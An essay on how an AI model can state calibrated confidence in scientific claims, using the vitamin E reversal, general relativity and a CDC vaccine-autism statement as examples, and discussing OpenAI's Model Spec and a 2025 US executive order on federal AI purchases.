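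In 1993 a highly cited study reported that people who took vitamin E had less coronary disease. In 1996 a randomized trial reported that vitamin E substantially reduced nonfatal heart attacks in patients with diseased arteries. In 2000 a more powerful study found no effect. Ruhmkorff uses the reversal as an example of early medical findings that failed.

A sensible model in 1997 would have been quite confident that people who took vitamin E had less heart disease, because researchers had observed this directly. It would have been much less confident that the pills were the cause, because people who take vitamins tend to look after themselves in other ways. The randomized trial was a good reason to be more confident that the pills helped, but a single trial isn't enough to justify high confidence. The proposed mechanism, that vitamin E slows chemical damage to cholesterol in the arteries,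 was plausible but deserved still less confidence as an explanation of fewer heart attacks.

The most useful policy here is to discount a new finding according to its field's record. John Ioannidis found a 41% failure rate among retested, highly cited clinical findings and a 33% rate among less-cited papers from the same journals, so the highly cited findings were no more reliable. Nobody had these figures in 1997, and the vitamin E studies are among the failures they include, but a model can use them today to judge claims about new supplements. If a new study reports that a pill prevents heart disease, the model might start with a probability of around 0.5 and expect one large trial to raise or lower it substantially.

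### What to say along with the number

A credence of 0.95 in "general relativity" is of little use to someone who doesn't know which of the four meanings it applies to. Suppose a user asks whether general relativity is true. A poor answer would be:

General relativity is one of the most successful theories in science, but it could still be replaced one day, because no theory can ever be proved.

Every sentence in this answer is defensible, but the user can't tell whether to trust the theory for anything in particular. With the name changed, the same words would fit evolution or string theory. A flat "yes, experiments have proved it" would be poor for the opposite reason. A better answer would be:

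> I'm more than 99% sure that general relativity's predictions about gravity are right wherever physicists have been able to check them carefully, from satellite clocks to colliding black holes. I'd give it less than a 5% chance of being exactly true, because it breaks down inside black holes and doesn't yet fit with quantum theory. If two independent experiments found the same departure from its predictions, I'd become much less sure that it's accurate under the conditions they tested.

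This answer attaches each number to a claim, gives the range in which physicists have tested the theory, and describes evidence that would change the model's credence. If a user then objects ten times without mentioning any such evidence, the model has already explained why its credence should stay the same.

Not every user needs this much detail. A child doing homework may need only the first sentence and a short warning about black holes. The numbers are rough, so a model should prefer "less than 5%" to "3.7%". It matters more that the short answer and the long one reflect the same beliefs. When the model's own estimate differs from the experts', it should report both. For example, it could explain that some cosmologists are convinced dark energy has changed over time, that the statistical case is still weak, and that the model considers the question open.

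### What developers and governments require

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, directs them to favor positions with the strongest scientific support and to express uncertainty when they are unsure. As a rule of thumb, it ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer below everything else. This ranking is sensible for questions whose answers can be checked, but it gives less guidance on whether a theory is exactly true, since nobody can yet tell which answers to that question are right.

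OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can therefore explicitly ask for a one-sided case against an accepted theory, but a model shouldn't make one just because the user seems to want it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes, and that calibrated expressions of uncertainty may need different training techniques from other behaviors. Rewards based on the Brier score are one candidate.

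OpenAI has also released a set of tests that covers as many of the rules as possible with a few examples each. These tests can show whether a model hedges about the shape of the Earth, but they have too few examples to measure its calibration, which takes many claims at each level of confidence.

An executive order that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets similar requirements for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

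These requirements are reasonable, but a model could have met both sets in 1880 while being 99% sure that the ether existed, which was then the position with the strongest scientific support. The best-supported theory can still be more likely false than true, as when it deserves a credence of 0.4 and three rivals deserve 0.2 each. Neither document explains how confident a model should be in the leading theory, or how much a field's poor record should lower that confidence.

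They also don't settle what to do when an official body disagrees with the experts. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote on its website that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, because studies have not ruled out the possibility. Medical organizations objected. The evidence supporting them includes a Danish study that followed more than 650,000 children and found no increase in autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The agency was setting a standard that no evidence could meet, because no study can rule out every possible link.

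The federal order doesn't specify whether an agency's own website counts as reliable information. A model that treated the agency's page as decisive would call a very well-tested claim uncertain, but one that ignored the page would fail a user who asked for the agency's position. A better answer would attribute the statement to the agency, describe the studies, and stay nearly certain that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't cause autism.
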